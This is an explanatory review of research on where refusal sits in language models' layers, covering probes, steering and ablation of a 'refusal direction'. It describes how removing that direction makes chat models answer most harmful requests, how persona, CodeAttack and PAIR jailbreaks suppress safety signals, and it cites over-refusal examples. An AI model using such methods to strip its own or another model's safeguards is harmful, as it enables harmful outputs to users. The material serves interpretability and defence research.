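# Do different methods agree on which layers of a language model carry its safety behaviour?

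## What it means to say that a layer carries refusal

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Researchers call this declining "refusal". Almost all of these models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers in order. Since 2024, researchers have done a good deal of work to find out which layers produce refusal.

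The answer matters because several defences act on chosen layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing a band of layers during later training. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues change the weights of particular layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the activity of certain layers to pick out harmful training data. Each defence relies on safety behaviour having been located correctly. But in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) see no consensus on what a "safety region" is. Some researchers use the term for individual weights, others for neurons or whole layers.

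### From prompt to answer

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 entries in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular prompt. Much of the confusion about where refusal sits comes from not distinguishing weights from activations.

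The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that each token position keeps from the bottom of the stack to the top. A layer, or transformer block, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions: a few dozen attention heads work side by side, and each weighs the tokens so far and copies something from them. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, and also known as the feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position separately, by way of several thousand intermediate values called neurons. Both parts add their output to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole of a layer's work is

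stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, applies this rule to every layer in turn, so that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector taken from the stream after layer 15 therefore contains contributions from all fifteen layers, not just layer 15. A signal that layer 6 added will still be there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

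After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again, building the answer one token at a time.

Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a template with markers that open the user's turn, close it and open the assistant's turn. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the markers after the request post-instruction tokens, and take their measurements there. These tokens are a natural choice because they are identical for every prompt, they come after the whole request, so attention can draw on all of it, and the model chooses the first token of its answer at the last of them. A claim about a layer is therefore nearly always a claim about that layer at some token position,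 and the same layer may hold quite different information at a dangerous word and at the end of the template.

### What safety training changes

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model language and general knowledge. Post-training then adapts it to its users and, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), largely shapes whether and when it refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model.

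Safety training doesn't have to add components to a model. It can keep the same layers and change only the values of their weights, so researchers can compare an aligned model (one with safety training) with its unaligned base by subtracting one from the other, weight by weight. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill". Researchers searching for refusal have to check for over-refusal as well.

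### How researchers score a refusal

The score that takes the least compute doesn't require the model to generate an answer. Models tend to begin their refusals with a few stock phrases, and Arditi and colleagues list the tokens that open those phrases for each family of models. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens as the first token of its answer. If P is this sum, their score is log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. Because the score takes a single pass through the model, it suits experiments that try every layer in turn.

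A second method is to have the model write its answer and search the text for phrases typical of refusals. Arditi and colleagues use twelve, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a match anywhere in the text. Other researchers use a judge, which is a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard is commonly used for this and labels each answer safe or unsafe. Zong and colleagues inspected all their answers by hand.

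These scores measure different things. Arditi and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model, with its refusal artificially weakened, that was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the evidence shows a round Earth. The answer contains none of the twelve phrases, so the keyword score does not count it as a refusal, and the judge rated it safe. But it opens with the token "I", which the opening-token score treats as the start of a refusal in Llama 3. The reverse also occurs when a model says that it cannot help and then helps, which the keyword score counts as a refusal and the judge rates as unsafe.

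In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by matching refusal phrases and by having a judge rate their safety. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers, a little over a tenth. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer matched no refusal phrase but the judge called it safe. They therefore do not infer a refusal rate from the share of unsafe answers. They also check that the text is coherent by measuring how probable it is under the original model, because an experiment that makes a model incoherent will also stop it from giving harmful advice, and that is not evidence of a safety mechanism.

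### Four questions in one

"Where is refusal?" can mean at least four things.

Saying that a layer carries refusal can mean that an observer can read harm or refusal from its activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier. They record the activations at one layer for a hundred or so harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that separates the two groups, test it on new prompts, and repeat this at every layer. A still simpler version subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and measures how far a new prompt's activation lies along the resulting direction. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. As Barez and colleagues explain, the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies harm, such as vocabulary, and later layers may ignore even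 a true signal. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

Probes for refusal are also hard to interpret because, in most datasets, the harmful prompts are the ones the model refuses. A probe that separates them from the other prompts may be detecting the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) treats the step from harmfulness to refusal as a separate question.

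It can also mean that an intervention at that layer changes refusal. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector, multiplied by some strength, to the stream while the model runs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the inserted activation was enough to cause the refusal. This is causal evidence, which is stronger than a probe can give. However, it shows only that an intervention at this layer can change refusal, and interventions at many other layers may do the same. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue that a successful edit is by itself little or no evidence that the behaviour resides at the edited spot. To support that claim, a researcher would have to look for equally good edits elsewhere and fail to find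 them.

In a third sense, a layer carries refusal if the model needs it in order to refuse. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or only a direction in the stream. To ablate a direction r of length one, they replace each activation x with x − (x·r)r, so that nothing along r remains. If refusal disappears and the model otherwise works normally, refusal depended on what was removed. If refusal survives, the result is ambiguous, because another component may have done the same job. Removing a larger part also disrupts more of the model's other behaviour. Models have billions of weights, too many to ablate one by one, so for weights researchers mostly estimate the effect. One common method uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026)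 describes this method as a fast approximation to a real intervention.

Finally, the question may be which weights training changed to make the model refuse. Activations cannot settle this. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component may look critical during a run only because it gathers and amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the capability was written into another component's weights. Sun and colleagues therefore copy selected weights from a specialised model into its base model, keep the input fixed, and measure how much of the capability transfers. They study instruction-following this way, and Zong and colleagues apply the same idea to refusal, calling it weight transplant. The method's weak point is the choice of models, because two models seldom differ in refusal alone, and some of the changed weights will relate to tone, format or general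 helpfulness.

Four methods can be applied correctly to the same model and still point to different layers. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, counted from 1, pretraining has produced an MLP in layer 6 that adds a signal at any word that refers to a dangerous topic. Attention in layer 12 copies the signal to the last token of the template. There, the MLPs of layers 16 and 17 each independently turn it into a strong push towards "I cannot". Safety training changed only those two MLPs. A probe at the last token detects the signal from layer 12 to the top. Adding the signal at that token causes refusal if it is done at any point up to the input of layer 17, but not after it. Ablating one layer at a time stops refusal only for layers 6 and 12, because without either one the signal doesn't reach the last token. Ablating layer 16 or 17 alone doesn't stop refusal, because the other layer is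 enough to cause it. Comparing the weights from before and after safety training shows changes only in layers 16 and 17.

| Method | What the researcher does | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, or difference of averages | Classifies prompts from one layer's activations | Where can one read harm or refusal? |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the stream during a run | Where does an intervention change refusal? |
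| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | Where does an intervention change refusal? |
| Scaling or editing a layer | Strengthens, weakens or rewrites a layer's weights | Where does an intervention change refusal? |
| Ablation | Removes a direction, neuron, head or layer | What does refusal depend on? |
| Weight and neuron scores | Estimates the effect of removing each one | What does refusal depend on? (an estimate) |
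| Weight comparison | Subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's | Where did training change the weights? |
| Weight transplant | Puts aligned weights into the base model | Which of the changed weights bring refusal with them? |

Studies can combine methods from different rows. Researchers often choose a layer with a probe and then steer at that layer, so their conclusion is subject to the limits of both methods.

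### Comparing layers across models

Layer 16 is near the top of Gemma 2B (18 layers), halfway up Llama 3 8B (32 layers) and a fifth of the way up Llama 3 70B (80 layers). Comparisons between models of different sizes therefore use relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, which is 0.89, 0.50 and 0.20 in these three cases. This measure is only a convenience, because two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth.

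Papers number layers differently. Zong and colleagues call the lowest layer 0, Sun and colleagues call it 1, and Arditi and colleagues start from 1 in their equations but from 0 in their list of selected layers. Papers also differ on what they mean by the stream at a given layer. For Zhang and colleagues it is the vector that enters the layer, and for Barez and colleagues it is the vector that leaves. Depending on the combination, "the activation at layer 12" may include the output of eleven, twelve or thirteen layers. A difference of up to two layers is trivial in an 80-layer model, but in Gemma 2B two layers are 11% of the total depth, enough to make two identical results look like a disagreement.

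## Reading activations: where harm is recognised and where refusal is represented

### Comparing pairs of prompts

The simplest way to read a layer involves no training at all. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each prompt and compare prompts two at a time. Their measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

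cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their length. One method averages it at every layer over many pairs of harmless prompts, and then over many pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. Any two prompts differ in topic and wording, so the harmless pairs show how much difference to expect when neither prompt is harmful. If the mixed pairs are less similar than the harmless pairs at a given layer, something about harmful prompts sets their activations apart there.

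In aligned models, there is no gap between the two averages in the lowest layers. The gap then widens over a series of layers and stays roughly level through the final layer. Researchers who repeated the comparison in 2026 with nine more sets of harmful prompts found the same pattern, so it is not specific to one set. Shen Li and colleagues find no gap at any depth in pre-trained base models.

The plateau is expected, because the residual stream carries a lower layer's signal upwards. Only the rise therefore helps locate the safety behaviour, and the layer with the largest gap has no special importance, since it could fall anywhere on the plateau. Even the rise gives only a rough location, so the researchers scale the weights of layers in a second stage to find the exact limits of their safety layers.

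### Training a classifier at every layer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, used probes instead. They took harmful prompts from three public collections, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. They drew 500 samples and held back 30% for testing. At each layer they trained two classifiers on the activation at the last token: a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, and a small neural network with 100 neurons. Both classifiers are deliberately too weak to learn what makes a request harmful from scratch, so if they succeed, the language model's activations must already mostly separate harmful prompts from normal ones.

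The classifiers' accuracy was close to guessing on the embeddings, before any layer had run. It approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more. The tests covered base and chat versions of models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did about as well on the base models as on the chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that safety training only connects those concepts to a refusal.

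The nearly perfect separation in the lowest layers and in a pre-trained model contradicts the cosine comparison, which finds no difference in either.

A harder version of the test suggests that some of the conflict comes from the measurement methods. The classifiers had to sort prompts into three groups: normal prompts, plain harmful ones, and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded or padded to get past a model's refusal. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

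| Model | Classifier | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | linear | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | small network | 0.329 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | linear | 0.313 | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | small network | 0.329 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
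| Mistral 7B v0.2 | linear | 0.313 | 0.318 | 0.613 | 0.960 | 0.996 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | small network | 0.329 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

In Mistral, the small network classifies the three kinds of prompt with 97% accuracy after the first layer (layer 0), while the linear classifier does no better than chance on the same activations. The prompts therefore appear to become distinguishable around layer 3 with the linear classifier, but at layer 0 with the network.

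### How both readings can be right

Cosine similarity and a trained classifier can differ even more widely than two classifiers do. Suppose that an activation has three entries. The first is the same for every prompt, the second depends on the topic, and the third is zero unless the request is harmful. In an early layer, take these three prompts:

- a harmless question about cooking: (10, 3, 0)
- a harmless question about computers: (10, −3, 0)
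- a harmful request about computers: (10, −3, 0.2)

The cosine between the two harmless prompts is 0.8349, and between the cooking question and the harmful request it is 0.8347. This gap of 0.0002 would be invisible on a graph, especially with the scatter of real prompts around it. Yet a classifier that uses only the third entry, with a threshold of 0.1, makes no mistakes.

If later layers raise the third entry of the harmful request from 0.2 to 5, its cosine with the cooking question drops to 0.753 and the gap becomes 0.08, which is easy to see. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, because it was already perfect.

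Cosine similarity does not reweight the entries of an activation vector, so large entries dominate whether or not they relate to harm. A classifier learns its own weights and can magnify a tiny entry. The cosine gap therefore measures how large the harm signal is compared with everything else in the residual stream, while the classifier's accuracy measures whether there is any usable signal.

On this account, the two sets of results are consistent because pretraining leaves a weak signal that a classifier can detect from the first few layers on, and safety training makes the middle layers amplify that signal until it shows up in the raw angle between activations. Two other pieces of evidence also support this account.

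Zhou and colleagues also used the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, converting the vector into token probabilities. This gives a rough guess at what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In Llama 2 7B chat, the early layers give meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24, the guesses become positive words for normal prompts and negative words for harmful ones. The remaining layers refine these words into the opening of an answer or a refusal. In base models, the middle layers produce the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of prompt. So this method also shows a difference between aligned and base models in the middle layers.

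The researchers also measured how uniform these guesses are. At each layer, they took the five most likely guesses for each harmful prompt, found the five tokens that appeared most often across prompts, and averaged the share of prompts in which each of those tokens appeared. Over layers 16 to 23, this share averages 0.66 for Llama 2 7B chat and 0.25 for Vicuna 7B. Across seven chat models, harmful requests tend to succeed less often when the guesses are more uniform, with a correlation of −0.52 for plain requests and −0.81 for jailbreaks. But seven models is a small sample, and the three Llama models are both the safest and the most uniform, so the correlation may reflect Meta's training as much as any general mechanism.

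The other evidence comes from OLMo, a family of language models whose developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on experiments by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, takes harmfulness directions from these checkpoints and adds them to the activations of the finished Instruct model. Directions from late in pretraining already have the expected effect on the finished model, but only modestly. Directions from any checkpoint after the start of post-training work much better. Pretraining evidently produces something related to harm, and post-training changes it considerably.

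### What else a classifier might be reading

The early accuracy may instead come from classifiers detecting wording. People who compile collections of harmful prompts phrase things differently from GPT-4 when it writes normal questions. A classifier could use that difference without any information about harm, and it would work equally well on a base model.

The poor score on the embeddings is a weak control for wording, though Zhou and colleagues offer it as proof that their classifiers do not simply overfit. They classify only the last token's embedding, and a chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so that embedding contains no information about the request. In the three-way test, the linear classifier scores exactly 0.313 on the embeddings of all ten models, as one would expect if every prompt gave it the same input. A single layer of attention is enough to bring a blend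 of the prompt's words to the last position. A better control would train the classifier on the average embedding of all the words in the prompt, to measure how well it does from vocabulary alone.

This objection applies less to the cosine comparison, because the pre-trained model acts as a control. It receives the same prompts, with the same differences in wording, and no gap appears. Wording alone therefore isn't enough to produce the gap in the aligned model.

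Sim and Park (*Geometry-Lite*, 2026) show how much a probe can depend on its prompts. They trained probes on nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, the test prompts came from the same seven benchmarks as the training prompts. In another, they trained each probe on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh.

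| Probe | Same benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, trained boundary | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference of averages | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, trained boundary | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The best single-layer probe's score drops by 0.1 on unseen prompts, and it falls to about 0.75 on two of the benchmarks, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. The difference of averages starts with a lower score but drops much less.

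Sim and Park also measured the separation between the two groups in the last third of the layers, as the distance between them divided by the spread within them. For a trained boundary, it was 2.80 on the training benchmarks and 0.85 on the three hardest unseen ones. For the difference of averages, it was 1.06 and 0.95. Most of the trained boundary's separation therefore did not carry over to unfamiliar prompts, where it had no advantage over the difference of averages. The early-layer accuracy in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* comes from trained classifiers tested on prompts from the same sources as their training prompts, so it should also fall on unfamiliar prompts, though it is hard to say by how much without repeating the experiment.

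### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Both methods so far read the last token of the prompt, and neither separates whether a request is harmful from whether the model is about to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the model has one representation for harmfulness and another for refusal, and that the two are easiest to tell apart by reading two different tokens.

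They first observed that the model refused far fewer harmful requests when they left out the template tokens that follow the user's request, such as the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama 2. The request itself was still complete, so something that matters to refusal apparently happens at the closing tokens, even though those have no content of their own.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. They computed the centres of two groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and checked which centre the mistakes lay closer to. They did this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. At the last instruction token, harmful requests lie near other harmful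 requests even if the model goes on to answer them. At the last template token, requests group by whether the model will refuse them, so harmful requests that it will answer lie near the harmless ones, and harmless requests that it will refuse lie near the refused ones. Among the positions they examined around the end of the instruction, only the last instruction token showed grouping by harmfulness.

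The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is a difference taken at the template's last token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that the cosine between them in Llama 2 is only around 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. Harmfulness directions also vary more across types of harm than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* similarly reports that the directions for different types of harm occupy a common region of the activation space but do not merge into one as training goes on.

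### A steering test that separates the two

Adding either direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it. The refusals alone cannot show that one direction is about harm and the other about refusing, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They put the request in a sentence starting "User wants to", ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that thinks the request harmful now has to answer with a word of assent. Their slides illustrate the results with two requests:

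| Request | Vector added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| make a cake | none | No |
| make a cake | harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| make a cake | refusal direction | No |
| make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| make a bomb | harmfulness direction, reversed | No |
| make a bomb | refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction leaves its answer at "No", the same as with nothing added, so that vector might have had no effect. But when the question is whether making a bomb could cause harm, the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". It is hard to see how a vector representing harmfulness could do that, whereas a push towards words of refusal, regardless of the question, explains both answers.

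It also raises a doubt about the name "refusal direction". When the team posted a summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that replying "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers accepted that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting particular tokens, and said its name mainly describes its function. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline to help, and sometimes still say something like "No". It remains unsettled whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or just the habit of opening with certain words.

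Either way, a researcher who reads the activations layer by layer at the template's last token is mostly tracing how refusal forms. Pre-trained models seldom refuse, which may be another reason why the cosine comparison shows nothing in them.

### The same two directions at every depth

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed the two directions at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In Llama the directions are most alike around layer 12, at a relative depth of about 0.38, and furthest apart in the late layers, between 20 and 28. Qwen shows a similar pattern.

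This makes refusal hard to locate. Around layer 12, a probe is unlikely to distinguish harmfulness from refusal because a single direction represents both. Claims that refusal is represented at layer 12 and that harmfulness is represented there would therefore rest on almost the same measurement. The two concepts can be distinguished near layer 27, but the model may have done much of the relevant computation by then.

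Both directions come from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and differ only in the token at which the activations are read. Chua and colleagues also take a second measurement from the model's answer, averaging the activations over its first 32 tokens. For refusal, they compare refusals of a harmful prompt with harmful answers, which they obtain by ablating the refusal direction. This keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result. For harmfulness, they compare harmful answers with ordinary ones. At layer 27, the prompt and answer directions agree for both harmfulness and refusal, while the harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four directions lie along a single axis.

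From this they built a score for each layer,

score = (1 − |cos(H, R)|) × (1 − |cos(H′, R′)|) × |cos(H, H′)| × |cos(R, R′)|

where H and R are the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and H′ and R′ are those in the answer. It is high only where the two concepts are distinct and each keeps its direction from prompt to answer. Plotted against relative depth, the curves for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B overlap, which is some of the better evidence that relative depth is a sensible way to compare models of one family.

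HARC, the training method derived from this, trains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions at once in the top-scoring layers. The aim is for recognising harm to lead reliably to refusal. The layers were 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the share of successful attacks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. After training, the two directions were also closer together in the layers above the trained ones, while the layers below hardly changed.

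These results are good for a method that starts from a reading of activations, but they are weaker as evidence for location. The search for high-scoring layers excluded those at the bottom and top of the stack, and in both models the chosen band extends to the upper limit of the search, so the cut-off may have partly determined where the band ends. Wang and Veitch's objection to successful edits also applies here.

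### How sharply depth matters

*Geometry-Lite* tested nine models and found no single layer where probes detected harm noticeably better than elsewhere. Sim and Park picked the best layer for each model, and its probe averaged 0.941, compared with 0.933 for a probe on the final layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 0.947. Scores varied almost as much between random splits of the data as between the best and final layers, so a researcher who reports the layer with the highest accuracy may well be reporting noise.

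Combining layers helped more than choosing one. At each layer, Sim and Park computed a margin, the signed distance of a prompt's activation from the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then tested which features of the series of margins distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Features that describe the prompt's position, such as its final margin or the share of layers in which it is on the unsafe side, scored 0.954 alone. Features that describe movement from one layer to the next scored 0.900, and those that describe the overall shape of the path scored 0.851. Adding both to the position features raised the score only to 0.955. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in that they stay on the unsafe side through many of the layers.

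Using several layers helps more at the low false-alarm rates a safety filter would need. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless prompts are flagged, the best single-layer probe catches 69% of harmful prompts and Geometry-Lite catches 75%. These results don't identify a particular band of layers. They agree well with the plateau in the cosine comparison and suggest that accuracy by depth is a poor guide to where the signal originates.

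### Readable but not decisive

A signal that can be read from a model's activations may have little influence on what the model does. Chua and colleagues studied jailbreaks that all got the model to comply, and read the activations at layer 27, where harmfulness and refusal are easy to distinguish. Jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active, so a probe for refusal would have wrongly predicted that the model would decline.

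For the persona attacks and PAIR, the harm and refusal signals both returned strongly in the model's activations once it had begun to write the harmful text, but it kept writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal comes too late, when the prompt has already committed the model to an answer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the same separation after changing the weights. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, as an attacker might, and read the last instruction token again. The harmfulness representation had hardly changed, even though the models now complied. For this reason they propose using it as a safeguard, which they call Latent Guard. A probe at that token would give almost the same result for a model that refuses harmful requests and for one that carries them out.

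## Steering: where changing an activation changes refusal

Because a probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use, researchers also change activations and check whether the answers change. Much of this work builds on a method that Arditi and colleagues tested on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal: removing it prevents most refusals, and adding it causes them.

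### Finding a refusal direction

The method starts with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. Pick a layer, and a token in the part of the chat template that follows the request. If μ is the average activation there over the harmful instructions, and ν the average over the harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector is

r = μ − ν

The vector points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and token gives a different vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidates.

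Researchers use such a vector in two ways. Activation addition adds it to the stream:

x′ = x + r

Arditi and colleagues do this at every token, but only at the layer the vector came from. Directional ablation replaces the activation x with x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is the vector scaled to length one. They apply it at every token and in every layer, both before attention and before the MLP, so that the direction is absent throughout the model.

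Suppose that at some layer harmful requests average 6 along r̂ and harmless ones average 1, so r has length 5. Adding r to a typical harmless request moves it from 1 to 6, the harmful average. Subtracting r moves a typical harmful request from 6 to 1, but it moves a harmless one from 1 to −4, well outside the normal range. Ablation sets the component along r̂ to 0 for both. Subtraction and ablation are therefore different tests, although both weaken refusal.

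Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablation sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

An ablated model can still refuse some harmful requests. Llama 2's default system prompt, text placed before the conversation, includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On another set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without the system prompt and 23% with it. Qwen 7B, whose system prompt contains no safety instruction, gave similar results with and without it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the ablated Llama model can still follow a written instruction to be safe.

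### The layers that supplied the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate vector on 32 further harmful instructions and 32 harmless ones. Of the candidates that met three conditions, they selected the one whose ablation lowered the opening-token refusal score the most. Adding the vector had to make the average score on harmless prompts positive, ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. The table lists the selected layers, counted from 0, in order of relative depth.

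| Model | Selected layer / number of layers | Relative depth | Token, counted from the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21/80 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25/80 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12/32 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14/32 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 14/28 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 17/32 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10/18 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Qwen 14B | 23/40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Yi 34B | 37/60 | 0.62 | 1 |
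| Qwen 1.8B | 15/24 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Yi 6B | 20/32 | 0.62 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26/40 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Qwen 72B | 62/80 | 0.78 | 1 |

The median relative depth is 0.56, which is consistent with the common view that refusal forms in the middle layers. But the depths vary widely and differ by model family. Four of the five Llama models are below 0.45, while all eight others are at 0.50 or above. Depth also varies within Llama 2, whose three sizes are at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.26. Relative depth is therefore not consistent across model sizes here, although it was in the curves that Chua and colleagues plotted for Llama 3.1.

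Some of this variation may come from the selection rule. The limit on changes to harmless output was 0.1, and the selected vectors for Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B scored 0.092 and 0.091. The vector for Llama 3 70B averaged 0.126 on the test with harmless prompts, just above the cutoff of 0. Slightly different thresholds could have selected other layers in these models.

### Where the vector came from and where it acts

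The table says less about location than it seems to, for two reasons.

Arditi and colleagues left the top fifth of the layers out of their search because they were looking for something more abstract than a word. Near the top of the stack, a vector may simply point towards the token "I", with which many refusals begin. Ablating that vector would stop the model from writing the token, regardless of how the model had processed the request. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the table could not have shown a peak in the top fifth. In Qwen 72B, the highest layer allowed was 63 and the search selected layer 62, so the best vector may lie above the limit.

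Other criteria find strong signals in late layers. *Angular Steering*, by Vu and Nguyen (2025), measures how far activations in Qwen 2.5 7B lie along each layer's own refusal direction. The signal builds up gradually, levels off and then spikes near the last layer. Vu and Nguyen suspect that the spike reflects a final filtering step before the model picks a token, and they also exclude it when choosing a direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of refusals on sensitive topics, selects layer 42 of the 48 in Qwen3-Next-80B, a relative depth of 0.88. But it bases that choice on how well activations correlate with refusal, which measures how well refusal can be read from the layer rather than how much changing the layer affects refusal.

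The second reason is that the ablation acts on every layer. "Layer 12" in the row for Llama 3 8B means that the researchers measured the vector at layer 12 and then removed it from all 32 layers. The vector may work well because layer 12 gives the clearest estimate of a direction that many layers use. Activation addition acts at one layer, so it comes closer to a test of location, but the selection procedure uses it only as a pass-or-fail condition.

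A layer can supply an effective refusal vector without containing the components responsible for refusal, but researchers easily overlook this distinction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) takes a candidate vector from every layer, removes each in turn from the residual stream, and selects the layer where removing the vector leads to the most harmful answers. It then treats this as the intervention layer and looks there for the components responsible for refusal.

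### Every layer with its own direction

In July 2026, a researcher separated the two roles in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A first sweep over the layers identified layer 12 as the best source, the same layer that Arditi and colleagues had selected in Llama 3 8B. The main experiment then compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful requests:

| Ablation | Responses changed from refusal | Average refusal score |
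|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

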